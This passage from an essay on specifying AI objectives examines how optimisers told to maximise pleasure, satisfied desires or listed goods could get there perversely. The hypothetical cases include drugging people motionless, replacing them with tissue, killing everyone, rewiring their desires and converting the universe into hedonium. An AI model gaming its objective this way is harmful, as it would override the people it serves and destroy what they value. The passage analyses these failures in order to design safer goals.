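| Replaces everyone with 300 pieces of tissue | 0.2 each | **60** | 0.2 | 0 |
| Keeps all three motionless and drugged | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 10 | **30** |

A machine that maximises total pleasure chooses the tissue, and one that maximises average pleasure keeps only Carla. One that maximises the combined pleasure of the three listed people keeps them all alive, but drugs them so that they never move again.

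None of the three rules leads the machine to leave people alone, and a more egalitarian rule wouldn't either. If the machine maximised the score of the least happy person on the list, it would still choose the drugs, which raise that score from 4 to 10. Ana, Ben and Carla all have more pleasure when the machine drugs them, so any rule that rewards only increases in their pleasure will favour the drugs. The programmer has to measure something else about them to protect their condition.

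Other simple rules can fail more drastically. Aliman and Kester note that a machine can meet the goal of making all people happy by killing everyone, because nobody is then left to be unhappy. Muehlhauser and Helm expect a machine that minimises human suffering to kill everyone too, though probably painlessly.

As Aliman and Kester explain, Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations by how good they are can meet a certain set of ethical requirements. They think this result doesn't apply if the ranking also takes account of how the people making it feel about each change. In Parfit's puzzle, for example, people already in the huge population with barely acceptable lives might be horrified by a plan to reach the small, happy one, since it could involve letting most of them die out.

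A fixed list of people partly addresses this concern, because it favours those who already exist over happier replacements. But the objective gives the machine no direct reason to feed a newborn child until someone adds her to the list.

### Adding autonomy and knowledge

An objective could protect people's condition by counting goods other than pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that people value other things, because most of us dislike the idea of a world where a machine has maximised pleasure.

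In the 2011 essay *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, Muehlhauser makes this argument with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Scientists offer to connect your brain to a machine that will give you the greatest possible pleasure for the rest of a very long life. They will then launch you into deep space, where nobody can interfere. Most people say they would refuse. They want things besides pleasure, such as visiting Costa Rica or helping the people they love succeed.

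Muehlhauser supports this with evidence that wanting and liking can occur separately. In one experiment, rats that were short of salt for the first time showed brain activity associated with wanting when they tasted very strong salt, although they had never enjoyed it before. This suggests that animals can want something without having learned that it brings pleasure. But an addict can want a drug and see nothing good in it, so this is weak evidence about what people value, and their refusal of the machine is better evidence.

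Commenters on the essay suggested several replies for a hedonist. One thought that people's predictions about what they would do were nearly worthless. He had seen the pull of the online game World of Warcraft, and expected the streets to be deserted if such a machine were easy to get. Another suspected that the word "machine" puts people off by making them think of something like a morphine pump. A third pointed out that the essay refutes only one argument for maximising pleasure, which is that people want nothing else and an AI should give them what they want.

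The third reply is the best, because a hedonist can accept that people want many things and still hold that only pleasure is good for them. The essay doesn't refute that view. But even if the hedonist is right, a programmer who wants people to accept what her machine does to them has good reason to take their refusal seriously.

If whoever writes the objective adds autonomy and knowledge, they have to decide how to combine them with pleasure. Suppose an ordinary person scores 5 for pleasure, 6 for autonomy and 4 for knowledge. A machine could instead give that person 100 for pleasure and 0 for the others, or 100 for pleasure and only 2 for each of the others.

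| Life | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (5, 6, 4) | 15 | 120 | **4** |
| Pleasure only (100, 0, 0) | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Pleasure with token goods (100, 2, 2) | **104** | **400** | 2 |

Adding the scores lets a huge amount of pleasure make up for losing almost everything else. Multiplying them rules out a life with no autonomy or knowledge, but not one with very little. Counting only the lowest score works best in this example, because extra pleasure adds nothing while any other good scores lower.

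Including autonomy and knowledge in the objective helps only if the programmer has defined them well. If knowledge means the number of true things a person believes, the machine could fill her memory with the digits of pi. If autonomy means the number of options she has, it could offer her ten thousand nearly identical wallpapers. Prohibitions have the same problem. Muehlhauser and Helm note that a rule against harming humans needs definitions of both "harm" and "humans", and that defining harm as pain in the brain raises the same difficulties as defining happiness as pleasure in the brain.

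As with PERMA, the added goods would probably rule out a small piece of tissue, but the optimiser would still look for the way to satisfy all the definitions at once that uses the fewest resources.

### Giving people what they want

The programmer could tell the machine to give people what they want for themselves, instead of listing everything that is good for them. Most people want to keep their bodies, their memories and their freedom to refuse, so this instruction would seem to protect all three.

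A machine that maximised satisfied desires would have a reason to change the desires. Muehlhauser and Helm think it could satisfy desires more fully by rewiring people to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground than by building a utopia for them. A person's present desires are often inconsistent, so no world could satisfy all of them. Different people's desires also conflict, as when two people both want to win the same race. People who wanted only to lie on the ground wouldn't get in each other's way.

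The programmer could tell the machine to use the desires people had before it started work, much as Hibbard proposed for ratings of the future. That removes the machine's reason for rewiring people, but people don't always know what they want. In one study that Muehlhauser and Helm describe, men looked at photographs of two women and chose the woman they found more attractive. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking the men to explain their choice. Very few noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. One said he liked the woman's smile, although the woman he had chosen looked solemn.

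People also want things, such as cake, that they wish they didn't want. Muehlhauser and Helm therefore favour theories on which a machine should follow the desires people would have if they were better informed and had thought more carefully. In Yudkowsky's version, coherent extrapolated volition, the machine would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would follow those wishes where they agree.

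This is the most promising repair because people would not have to define every good in advance and could still correct their mistakes, but it is also the least finished. Muehlhauser and Helm list the main difficulties, including whose desires to use, how to work out what people would want, whether their desires would converge, and whether the calculation is possible.

They suggest that neuroscience might help. The brain seems to have several systems for valuing things, some based on habit and one used for deliberate planning. The planning system may be more consistent than people's behaviour, and researchers might be able to read a person's considered preferences from it. But a machine that relied on these readings would again have a brain-state objective, with all the problems of using a decoder as a target.

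Better-informed people might also change their minds about the pleasure machine. If the commenters are right that people refuse it mainly out of prejudice, the optimiser might conclude that they would accept it after enough thought. A programmer could guard against this by letting people veto the result, so that their actual refusal outweighed any prediction about what they would choose.

### Leaving one galaxy alone

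Bostrom considered a compromise that avoids most of these definitions. In a passage from *Superintelligence* that Häggström quotes, Bostrom supposes that maximising pleasure is the morally best thing to do. An AI that did so would turn all the matter it could reach, including us, into hedonium.

Bostrom suggests that we might agree to let the AI convert almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium while we keep "a small preserve, say the Milky Way". The AI would still convert about a hundred billion galaxies, and humans and other animals could flourish in the remaining one for billions of years. Häggström calls the compromise astonishing. It would sacrifice only about one part in a hundred billion of the possible pleasure by the hedonist's standard.

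An optimiser told only to maximise pleasure would avoid even that loss, so the programmer would have to write the preserve into the objective. Describing the preserve would be much easier than describing a person, because she could set a boundary in space without deciding whether Omar is an animal or a mind, or whether a head in a tank is alive. The machine would only have to leave everything inside the boundary alone.

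The optimiser would probably start on Earth, however, so it would need some of the galaxy's resources to leave. The programmer would have to say how much it could take and what it could do on the way out. She would also need to stop it from interfering later, for example if people in the Milky Way decided they wanted a second galaxy.
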